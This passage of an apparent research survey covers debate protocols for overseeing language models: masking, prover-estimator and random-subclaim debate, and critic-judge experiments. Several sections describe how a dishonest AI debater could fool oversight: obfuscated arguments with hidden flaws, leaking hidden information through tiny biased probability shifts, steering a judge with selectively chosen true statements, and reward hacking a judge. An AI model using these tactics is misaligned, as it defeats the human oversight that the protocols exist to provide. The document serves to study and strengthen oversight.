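|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Wikipedia for both | 63.3% |
| Web search for both | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia for one, web search for the other | 71.0% |

Giving agents evidence raised accuracy by about 11 points, and giving them different sources raised it by another 8. Agents with the same search tool tend to find the same documents, so they are more likely to miss the same facts. The benefit of searching again in every round is less clear. With GPT-4o-mini, a system that retrieved evidence once, before the debate, averaged 68.0%. Searching in every round scored three points higher, a difference that could be due to chance over 800 claims. With Llama-3.3-70B, searching in every round led by 17.5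 points. Rewriting the queries added only about 1.4 points on average.

The faithfulness score has two weaknesses. It compares a response with the retrieved documents, not the facts, so an agent that accurately repeats a false web page gets a perfect score. It also averages over all the statements, even though a single false one can determine the answer. If the documents support four of the five statements in a fence estimate but not the fifth, "each interval has one post", the estimate scores 0.8 and passes.

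### Hiding wrong answers between rounds

The simplest filter removes whole answers. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, proposed two ways to prune answers between rounds, one that keeps a varied set and one that keeps those most relevant to the question. They also proposed having a model look for misconceptions in the answers and refute them, so that the other agents receive a corrected version.

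Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, hide suspect answers before each new round. They tested two rules:

- Self-check: the model labels each answer from the last round "yes", "no" or "not sure" for correctness. Agents no longer see answers labelled "no". The designer decides whether to keep those labelled "not sure".
- Lowest perplexity: agents see only the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds a text. Low perplexity suggests that the model was confident when it wrote the answer.

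Tian and colleagues justify masking by assuming that an agent that reads *N* wrong answers has a probability of e^(−*αN*) of answering correctly, where a larger *α* means that the agent is easier to mislead. With *α* = 0.3, the probability is 100% after no wrong answers, 74% after one, 55% after two and 41% after three. Under this assumption, hiding a wrong answer always makes the agent more likely to answer correctly.

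The formula assumes this conclusion instead of explaining it. It doesn't count right answers, so hiding one by mistake doesn't lower the predicted accuracy. It predicts certain success if every answer is hidden, although in reality the agent would be back to answering alone. It also depends on the number of wrong answers, not their share, so it predicts lower accuracy as agents are added. If each of *n* agents is initially right with probability *p*, their expected accuracy in the next round is (*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*α*))^*n*. With *p* = 70% and *α* = 0.3, that is 78% for three agents and 45% for ten. But in Tian and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B, adding agents generally improved the results.

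They compared both rules with ordinary debate and with a vote. Each debate had three agents and two rounds, so it produced six answers, and the vote used six independent answers to match. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions.

| | Vote | Ordinary debate | Self-check | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 82.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
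| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 41.4% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 44.4% | 38.6% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

For the two mathematics models, masking recovered at most some of the accuracy lost in debate, and the vote was still more accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems, debate beat the vote, and masking reduced that gain. Most differences between the masking rules and ordinary debate are small compared with the variation between runs. The main exception is the nine-point gain from perplexity-based masking on MATH.

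How "not sure" answers were treated made more difference than the self-check itself. When Tian and colleagues also hid those answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 71.2% to 81.4% on MATH, but Qwen2.5-7B fell by two points. The same choice arises with yellow claims in the claim gate, and in both systems the best setting depended on the model or the task.

The self-check was also least reliable where errors were most common, since a model that can't solve a problem usually can't tell which solution is wrong either. Qwen2.5-7B caught all the wrong answers on 71% of GSM8K questions, 40% of MATH questions and 7% of MMLU-Pro questions.

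### Verification prompts and the final answer

Asking agents to verify each other's answers takes almost no extra work, but it may not help. *When Debate Helps* compared two prompts in debates with four agents and five rounds. Agents given the ordinary prompt had to compare the other solutions with their own and revise if necessary. Agents given the verification prompt had to name, before answering, the agreement or disagreement that mattered most for correctness. Final accuracy averaged 78.10% with the ordinary prompt and 78.17% with the verification prompt.

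The verification prompt made agents agree sooner and give up more right answers. After five rounds, at least one agent still had the right answer on 79.3% of questions with the verification prompt, compared with 81.6% with the ordinary prompt.

The same loss also occurs during a debate. These figures are averages over five benchmarks and four ways of choosing the agents, all using the verification prompt.

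| | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is right | 76.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| At least one agent is right | 84.0% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| All four agents agree | 66.5% | 72.1% | 86.1% | 91.7% | 95.8% |

Before the debate, the right answer was present but lost the vote on 7.9% of questions. By the fifth round this had fallen to 1.1%, but the vote's accuracy had risen by only 2.1 points, because many of the right minority answers had disappeared instead of winning. Nearly all of the gain came in the first two rounds, so stopping there keeps it and preserves more of the disagreement.

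A debate can change a vote's accuracy in three ways: it can recover right answers held by a minority, produce right answers that no agent had at the start, and lose right answers held by the majority. In one test on 300 questions, the initial vote scored 72.3%. The debate recovered 5.3 of the 11.7 points available from right minority answers, gained 0.7 points from new answers, and lost 2.0 points where the majority had been right, for a final score of 76.3%.

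The method for choosing the final answer also matters. In these experiments, the majority answer won, and a judge model reviewed the answers only when there was a tie. Applying this rule before any debate raised accuracy by just 0.4 points over the plain vote. Ties occurred on only 8.8% of questions, and the judge could not correct a wrong answer that had a clear majority.

*When Debate Helps* describes an alternative in which evidence can outweigh votes. Each answer's score is the sum of the model's initial belief in it, the number of agents that gave it, and the weight of the evidence from checking it. If three agents answer 10, 10 and 11 and the initial beliefs are equal, 11 wins only if the evidence for it is worth at least one vote more than the evidence for 10. The drawing of a single interval with two posts should be worth that much, but it would not count in a vote.

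This works only if models respond to good reasons and not just to repeated answers. The researchers tested this with saved debates in which some agents were right and others wrong, changing only the messages that one agent read. They removed all stated answers from the explanations and matched right and wrong explanations in length. The right explanations moved the agent further towards the right answer for both models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, on both question sets, so the models could weigh reasons to some extent. The experiment doesn't show that they would do so reliably when several peers repeat the same wrong answer.

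### Right claims removed and misleading claims passed

A filter can remove correct messages as well as incorrect ones. A filter that removes a share *w* of the incorrect messages and a share *f* of the correct ones raises the proportion of correct messages only if *w* is greater than *f*. Suppose that 60 of 100 messages are correct and that the filter removes 70% of the incorrect ones and 20% of the correct ones. It leaves 48 correct messages and 12 incorrect ones, so 80% of the remaining messages are correct.

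A checker with the same misconception as the agents may reverse these rates. If 30 of 100 messages are right and the filter removes 70% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, it leaves 9 right messages and 56 wrong ones. The share of right messages falls from 30% to 14%. A filter that works well on average can still fail in this way on questions where a vote also fails. Designers should therefore measure *w* and *f* separately for questions on which most agents are wrong.

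The mechanisms differ in how much they depend on the model's own judgment. Self-checks depend on it completely, and perplexity measures the model's confidence, which can be high for a common mistake. The claim gate and Tool-MAD add outside evidence, but a language model still decides what the evidence supports. Only the search for an exact quotation involves no such judgment, but it establishes the least. A designer can reduce the harm from a mistaken check by leaving a message out of the agents' prompts without deleting it, so the original answers remain available for an independent vote.

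Checks should also improve accuracy more than using the same number of tokens to generate extra answers. In Tian and colleagues' tests, the self-check used up to 66% more tokens than ordinary debate. Keeping only the answer with the lowest perplexity usually used about 30% fewer, because the agents had less to read. The vote typically used about half as many tokens as debate and was more accurate than either masking rule for the two mathematics models. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the claim gate avoided the planted error more often than a vote among separate teams would have.

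Finally, checking claims one at a time can't catch an argument that misleads by leaving something out. "The fence has ten panels" is true, and so is "every panel has a post at its right-hand end". Both claims would pass a gate, have good grounds and hold up under a search for evidence. Together they suggest that the fence has 10 posts, because neither mentions the eleventh, at the left-hand end of the first panel.

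## Splitting a claim into subclaims and checking one of them

In recursive debate, the judge checks only a small part of a long argument. One debater splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The first debater then splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim the judge can check directly. A claim gate also works with small claims, but it has to screen all of them, which is impractical for very long arguments.

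In the fence debate, the exchange might go like this:

1. A says that the 100-metre fence has 10 posts: 5 on the first 50 metres and 5 more on the rest.
2. C disputes the first part. A splits it into 2 posts on the first 20 metres and 3 more up to the 50-metre mark.
3. C disputes the first part again. A splits it into 1 post on the first 10 metres and 1 more at the 20-metre mark.
4. C disputes the single post on the first 10 metres. The judge sees that this stretch has a post at each end and rejects A's estimate.

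The judge never has to read the costings, which saves more reading when the argument is longer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

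For this to work, C had to know at every split which part was false. Irving and colleagues (2018) assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know. Real debaters can be sure that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong.

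At first, dishonest debaters won in simpler ways, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them:

- Some debaters avoided precise answers. The new rules made each side state its claims and its objections explicitly.
- Some made ambiguous statements and chose the convenient meaning later. The researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement. For human debaters, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point stood in for the copy.
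- Some made true claims that together suggested something false. The opponent could now dispute whether the subclaims supported the answer. In the fence debate, this rule would expose the argument that there are ten panels and that each has a post at its right-hand end.

They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that is easy to hide but very hard for an honest opponent to find. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

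Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a practical amount of time. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The debater therefore splits the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither part contains a prime factor. One of these subclaims is false, but the opponent would have to be able to factor the number to pick the false one at every split.

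This particular argument probably wouldn't fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. But the same trick works in general. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose any statement A that is 50% likely to be true and make two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false claim X by splitting it into two claims, "A" and "if A, then X". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can split each of these claims in a similar way. After *k* rounds there are 2^*k* claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

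In the less formal version, used in the physics debates, a debater supported the answer with a relevant-sounding subclaim that had about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer was wrong, then supported that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either was defending something true or had made enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it's unclear how hard the flaws were to find.

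A judge can't solve the problem by rejecting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. In the experiments, two honest arguments had about 30 subclaims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The largest disagreement about a final subclaim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small physics claim, which is hard for someone who isn't a physicist.

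Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument is either small or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

A 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out the entire argument. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, but the debaters lose the advantage of expanding only the disputed parts.

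### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the splitting but changed the opponent's task. The opponent only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. They call the debater that makes the argument the prover and its opponent the estimator.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a simplified account of the procedure:

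1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. It can make this depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover splits this subclaim, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new parts.
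6. The judge compares the new probabilities with the old one. If they differ in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains points. If its prediction was wrong, it loses points, and if it had said "about right", it scores zero.
7. They repeat steps 4 to 6 for a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true and scores the estimator's probability against that decision.

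The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. The points at stake more than double each round, so a late success outweighs all earlier losses. In the full protocol, the prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability, so an honest prover finishes slightly ahead even if the estimator makes no mistakes.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. The estimator has run the quick test and gives this claim a probability of 0%. The prover then splits the range at a point where the factor is equally likely to be in either part, and claims that there is no factor in the lower part and none in the upper part.

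The estimator gives the first subclaim a probability of 50%. Assuming the first is true, it gives the second 0%, because the factor must then be in the second part. These probabilities are consistent with 0% for the whole claim, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. If the prover picks the first subclaim and says that 50% is too low, it is right half the time, so its expected gain is zero. In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent would have to choose the part that contains the factor at each split, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row would be about 1 in 1,000.

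The prover needs to know where the flaw is to profit from the estimator's uncertainty. If neither side can find it, the estimator wins.

### What the proof covers

The paper proves two guarantees:

- An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it can answer its own subclaims and that its argument is stable.
- For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that needs comparable computing power and holds the prover's average gain from lying close to zero. This is true even if the argument is obfuscated or unstable.

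An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can't cause a large error in its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim is wrong 10% of the time. If the conclusion needs only two of three subclaims to be true, it can be wrong at most 15% of the time, because on average 0.3 subclaims are wrong and the conclusion is false only when at least two are. If it needs all of ten subclaims to be true, it could be wrong every time, with a different subclaim false each time. An obfuscated argument has this second structure, with nearly every step correct but a conclusion that is always false.

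The 15% is a worst case in which errors occur together. If the three subclaims failed independently, the conclusion would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. This distinction also matters for the proof. A July 2026 revision reports that the definition of stability caused an error in an earlier version's main theorem. The mistaken definition used each subclaim's probability given the answers to others. The corrected one uses each subclaim's overall probability, so it has to allow for errors that coincide.

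An unstable argument loses even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also prove that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports every basic claim, since a majority vote over the evidence is still correct when a few pieces are wrong. But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, because the protocol doesn't test for that, and three reports copied from the same source would look like a stable argument.

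In the comments on the post, Irving says that the estimator also needs to know what the prover knows, which is reasonable if both are copies of one model and the estimator can read the prover's working. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't assess.

The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong on a particular one. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and it constructs one with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because every step needs the correct answers. It doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

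### Does this solve the problem from 2020?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes wrote that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

She objects that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments by also rejecting honest arguments that look like them. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was always a safe option. The problem she and Christiano had described was telling the two kinds apart, and she doesn't think the new protocol does this for their original examples. On her reading of the 2025 definition, stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

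Barnes sees two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments could be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might recognise when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw. A mathematician can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so the absence of an objection to a long proof is informative. It is uninformative when the claim is that a number has no factor in a given range, because the debaters may not know whether the range contains one.

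Irving agreed with her comment. He and Brown-Cohen had written in the post that they do not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments, and the abstract of the 2026 revision says only that the protocol mitigates the problem. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, disagreed in part. He thought the result should change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, because it shows that they threaten only the protocol's ability to accept true answers, not its ability to reject false ones.

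Barnes has the better case on usefulness, because an oversight method that rejects most correct arguments would have few applications. The proof shows that a dishonest prover can't rely on obfuscation to win, but nobody has measured how many correct arguments the protocol rejects. Irving says that most later experiments were too small to detect obfuscation. Barnes would like to see experiments with well-trained judges that test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin.

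### Checking a random subclaim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that covers the same kinds of problems. The opponent either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors or draws a subclaim at random, and doesn't estimate any probabilities.

1. The debater answers the question.
2. It splits the claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. A rule that everyone has agreed on, such as a majority vote, turns these answers into a conclusion. If the conclusion doesn't match the debater's answer, the debater loses.
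3. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, the debater loses.
4. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim at random, and the debater has to defend its answer to that subclaim in the next round.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. The debater wins if its answer matches the person's.

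In Li and colleagues' example, a research agent says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. Each subclaim is that one of these papers is correct and supports the assumption, and at least 50 subclaims must be true for the claim to hold. The agent says that 66 are true.

If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the agent must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. If the opponent checks one of the 66 at random, it has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or 25.8%, of finding a false report.

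If the agent had claimed a narrow majority of 50 papers, a single false report could have decided the result, and the opponent might have had to check all 50. The chance of success depends on the size of the claimed majority:

| Papers said to support the claim | Minimum misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 55 | 6 | 10.9% |
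| 66 | 17 | 25.8% |
| 80 | 31 | 38.8% |
| 99 | 50 | 50.5% |

The same idea works for rules other than a majority vote. The opponent gives each subclaim a weight. If reversing the answers to a set of subclaims would overturn the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The opponent chooses the weights with the smallest sum that satisfies this condition. This sum is the sensitivity, which Li and colleagues call fractional block sensitivity.

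For the 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. For a claimed majority of 50 papers, the sensitivity is 50. If all 99 papers had to support the claim, it would be 99.

The opponent draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the debater's conclusion is false, correcting all the debater's false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The chance of drawing one of them is therefore at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

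### How many checks a false claim takes

A person may find it too hard to judge whether a paper is correct, so the debater has to split that claim too. With a sensitivity limit of *ρ*, each draw has a probability of at least 1/*ρ* of picking a false answer, and a run with *d* rounds of splitting has a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d* of exposing a false claim.

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, a single run has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. That is weak evidence, but the debaters can repeat the procedure with new random draws. Each run requires one human judgment, and the chance that a false claim survives 191 runs is (63/64)^191, or just under 5%. If every split has 99 parts, the full argument has 99³, or 970,299, endpoints.

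The number of runs rises steeply with the sensitivity limit:

| Sensitivity limit | Chance of exposure per run, three rounds | Runs for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |

Depth is just as expensive. With a limit of 4, six rounds instead of three would take about 12,300 runs.

Li and colleagues prove that honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides, the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest debater wins every run if it can find a split with low sensitivity at each level and answer all the subclaims. An honest opponent exposes any false claim with the probability given above. This guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate covers only the average question. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy also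 depends on the prover it faces.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn a person's answer only by asking. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a protocol that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9*ρ*^*d* human answers. For a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 58, compared with the 191 above. If a protocol asks fewer questions, there is always a set of endpoints that it rarely checks and whose answers, if different, would reverse the conclusion. The bound assumes that every endpoint is a different question.

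This result quantifies Barnes's objection. Honest arguments that need every step to be right have a high sensitivity, so they take a lot of work to verify however the random checks are chosen. A better protocol would have to use something else, such as the opponent's knowledge of where the flaw is. In the fence debate, both parts of every split have to be right, so the sensitivity is 2 and random draws reach the false endpoint after three splits only one time in eight, while C can go straight to it.

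### The human answers at the end

Li and colleagues treat the human answers at the endpoints as correct by definition, but even rare mistakes become a problem over hundreds of runs. The following calculation is not theirs. Suppose people wrongly reject 1% of true endpoints, independently of each other, and one rejected endpoint is enough to reject the whole claim. An honest debater would survive all 191 runs only 15% of the time. To keep the risk of rejecting a true claim below 5%, people could wrongly reject no more than about one in 3,700 true endpoints.

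The protocol could instead count how often the debater loses. With the same error rate, an honest debater would lose 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart reliably takes many more runs than finding a single contradiction. The debaters could also send each disputed endpoint to several people, which helps if those people make mistakes independently.

Errors that people share are harder to deal with. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if people consistently overestimate the probability of pleasant claims. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit the bias. Irving replied that this is a big issue and that protocols that tolerate certain kinds of systematic error might take on some of the burden.

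### An attempt to train the prover and the estimator

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, June 2026) tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They describe this as the first complete test of the protocol with reinforcement learning.

The experiment used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge and decided the final subclaims by a majority vote over several checks.

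Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each one, the models debated a batch of claims, and the estimator was trained to make its probabilities match the judge's answers. Every fifth iteration, the prover was also trained, with rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers. Guan and Hou later repeated the training with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

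Neither the estimator nor the prover learned reliably. The 1B estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

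Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. A game can have an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy, but training by small adjustments may never reach it. In their runs, incoherent subclaims made the judge's answers noisy. This left the estimator with little to learn from, and the prover then had no consistent errors to exploit. They argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of small models.

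The general point is sound, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it. But the experiment is weak evidence that the mismatch caused this failure. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and we can't tell where the incentives lead from a prover that has barely changed. According to the abstract, the agents converged on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that stayed close to its starting point.

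The models may also have been too weak for the task. The prover has to split a claim about a long passage into relevant parts, and the 3B model couldn't do this even after training. The 8B run took four days for 120 iterations, so a larger test was not feasible on the available hardware.

Guan and Hou acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow, although obfuscation becomes a serious problem mainly in deep arguments. They also ran no test with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment therefore shows only that a small-scale version of prover-estimator debate failed to learn before obfuscation arose, not whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments.

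They propose working up to the full game in stages. Researchers would first make sure that the judge's answers are consistent and that the subclaims follow from the claims. They would then train the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims before training the prover and the estimator together. Finally, they would run tests with hidden flaws.

Li and colleagues' protocol might be easier to train because its opponent only calculates the weights and draws a subclaim, neither of which it has to learn. The debater would still have to learn to write coherent and stable arguments, which Guan and Hou's prover had trouble doing. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so this advantage is untested.

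### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if a protocol always produced the right verdict, a debater could use the debate for other purposes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually many honest ways to win. A debater can choose among them based on what else it wants the judge to believe.

In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, using only true statements, and select the evidence so that the judge also blames neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the cause, and the opponent has no reason to bring it up. A protocol that splits claims gives the debater many such choices, because the debater also chooses the subclaims.

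Holland and colleagues analysed how a debater could reveal hidden information through its reports in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2024 protocol. In that protocol, a debater goes through a calculation and reports a probability at each step, and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far from its own estimate. To reveal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question, the debater can shift every report slightly up for "yes" or slightly down for "no". If the shift is small enough, the opponent almost never has grounds for a challenge, and the debater's chance of winning changes by less than 3 percentage points.

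A single shifted report reveals almost nothing, but over *T* steps with a shift of *Δ*, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to *Δ*²*T*, until the record reveals the whole answer. With half the shift, the debater needs four times as many steps to reveal as much.

The proof allows only shifts below about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, revealing one yes-or-no answer would take on the order of 6 million steps, though a long computation can have that many. The proof shows that the leak is possible in principle, and the bridge example is closer to how a language model might influence a person in practice.

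As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent steps, which exposes a constant shift because random errors mostly cancel out. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch the largest shifts that the single-step check misses. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater that uses the shift wins less than 1%. Catching a shift half as large requires a window four times as long, and the judge's work grows with the window.

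This check catches only bias in a consistent direction. A debater could raise some reports and lower others in a prearranged pattern, and the average would stay close to zero. The check also doesn't help with the bridge, where every statement is accurate and the debater influences the outcome by choosing which statements to make.

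## Letting a critic speak before the judge decides

The last chance to stop a wrong claim comes when an answer is complete and a judge is about to approve it. In proposer-critic debate, a second model, the critic, examines the answer at that point:

1. Answer. One model, the proposer, answers the question and explains its reasoning.
2. Critique. The critic tells the judge whether the answer is wrong and where.
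3. Rebuttal (optional). The proposer replies, and in some versions the critic speaks again.
4. Verdict. The judge accepts or rejects the proposer's answer.

In the fence debate, a critic can point out that a 10-metre fence has two posts. This gives the judge something to check besides the arithmetic, and the check takes a few seconds. But a critic can also talk the judge out of a right answer.

Accepting a wrong answer can do more harm when the judge's verdict is used as a training reward than when it only screens finished answers, where the error lets just one wrong answer through. In training, the error makes the model more likely to produce similar wrong answers. Over many training steps, this can lead to reward hacking, in which the model gets better at exploiting the judge's errors instead of at the task.

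### Two scores for a judge

Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B solve programming problems and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judge the solutions, with and without a critic. This table scales their results to 1,000 solutions:

| | Consultancy | Debate with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution, accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Right solution, rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong solution, accepted | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong solution, rejected | 103 | 176 |

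The judge's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 87.9%. But accuracy makes a lenient judge look better than it is, because most of the solutions are correct. A judge that accepted every solution would be right 73.7% of the time.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring right and wrong solutions separately and averaging the two scores. Each score is twice the number of correct verdicts on that type of solution, divided by that doubled number plus all the judge's errors. With consultancy, the score for right solutions is 1,404 / (1,404 + 195), or 0.88. For wrong solutions it is 206 / (206 + 195), or 0.51, so the macro-F1 is 0.70. With a critic, the two scores are 0.92 and 0.74, and the macro-F1 is 0.83. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.85 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.42.

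The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts in one formula. If *a* is the number of right solutions accepted, *b* wrong ones accepted, *c* right ones rejected and *d* wrong ones rejected, then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)).

The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the table it rises from 0.44 to 0.67. It is useful for tracking reward hacking because it falls both when a proposer misleads the judge into accepting wrong answers and when a critic misleads it into rejecting right ones.

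### Adding a critic without training

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer counted as correct if it matched the target grid exactly.

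The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model. The critic read the proposer's answer and chose whether to agree with it. Each then made two speeches without seeing the other's speech from the same round. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer and there was no critic.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | False acceptances, share of all verdicts |
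|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

For the first three pairs, the critic reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. These changes are measured as a share of all verdicts, so they understate the change for wrong answers. With a critic, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from about 61% to 33% for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5.

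The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, although the tests could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

Extra computation doesn't explain the gains on code. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points, and the Qwen3-4B judge's fell by 5.6.

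### A critic that knows more and a judge that checks

One of the programming tasks was to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given sum *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program reported that no such tree exists only when *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. After reading a critic's argument for the higher minimum, the judge worked out the minimum itself, tried a case that neither debater had run (three points and a sum of 3, where the minimum is 5) and rejected the program.

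In another task, the right output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic said the program failed on this input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the code contains no such case. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

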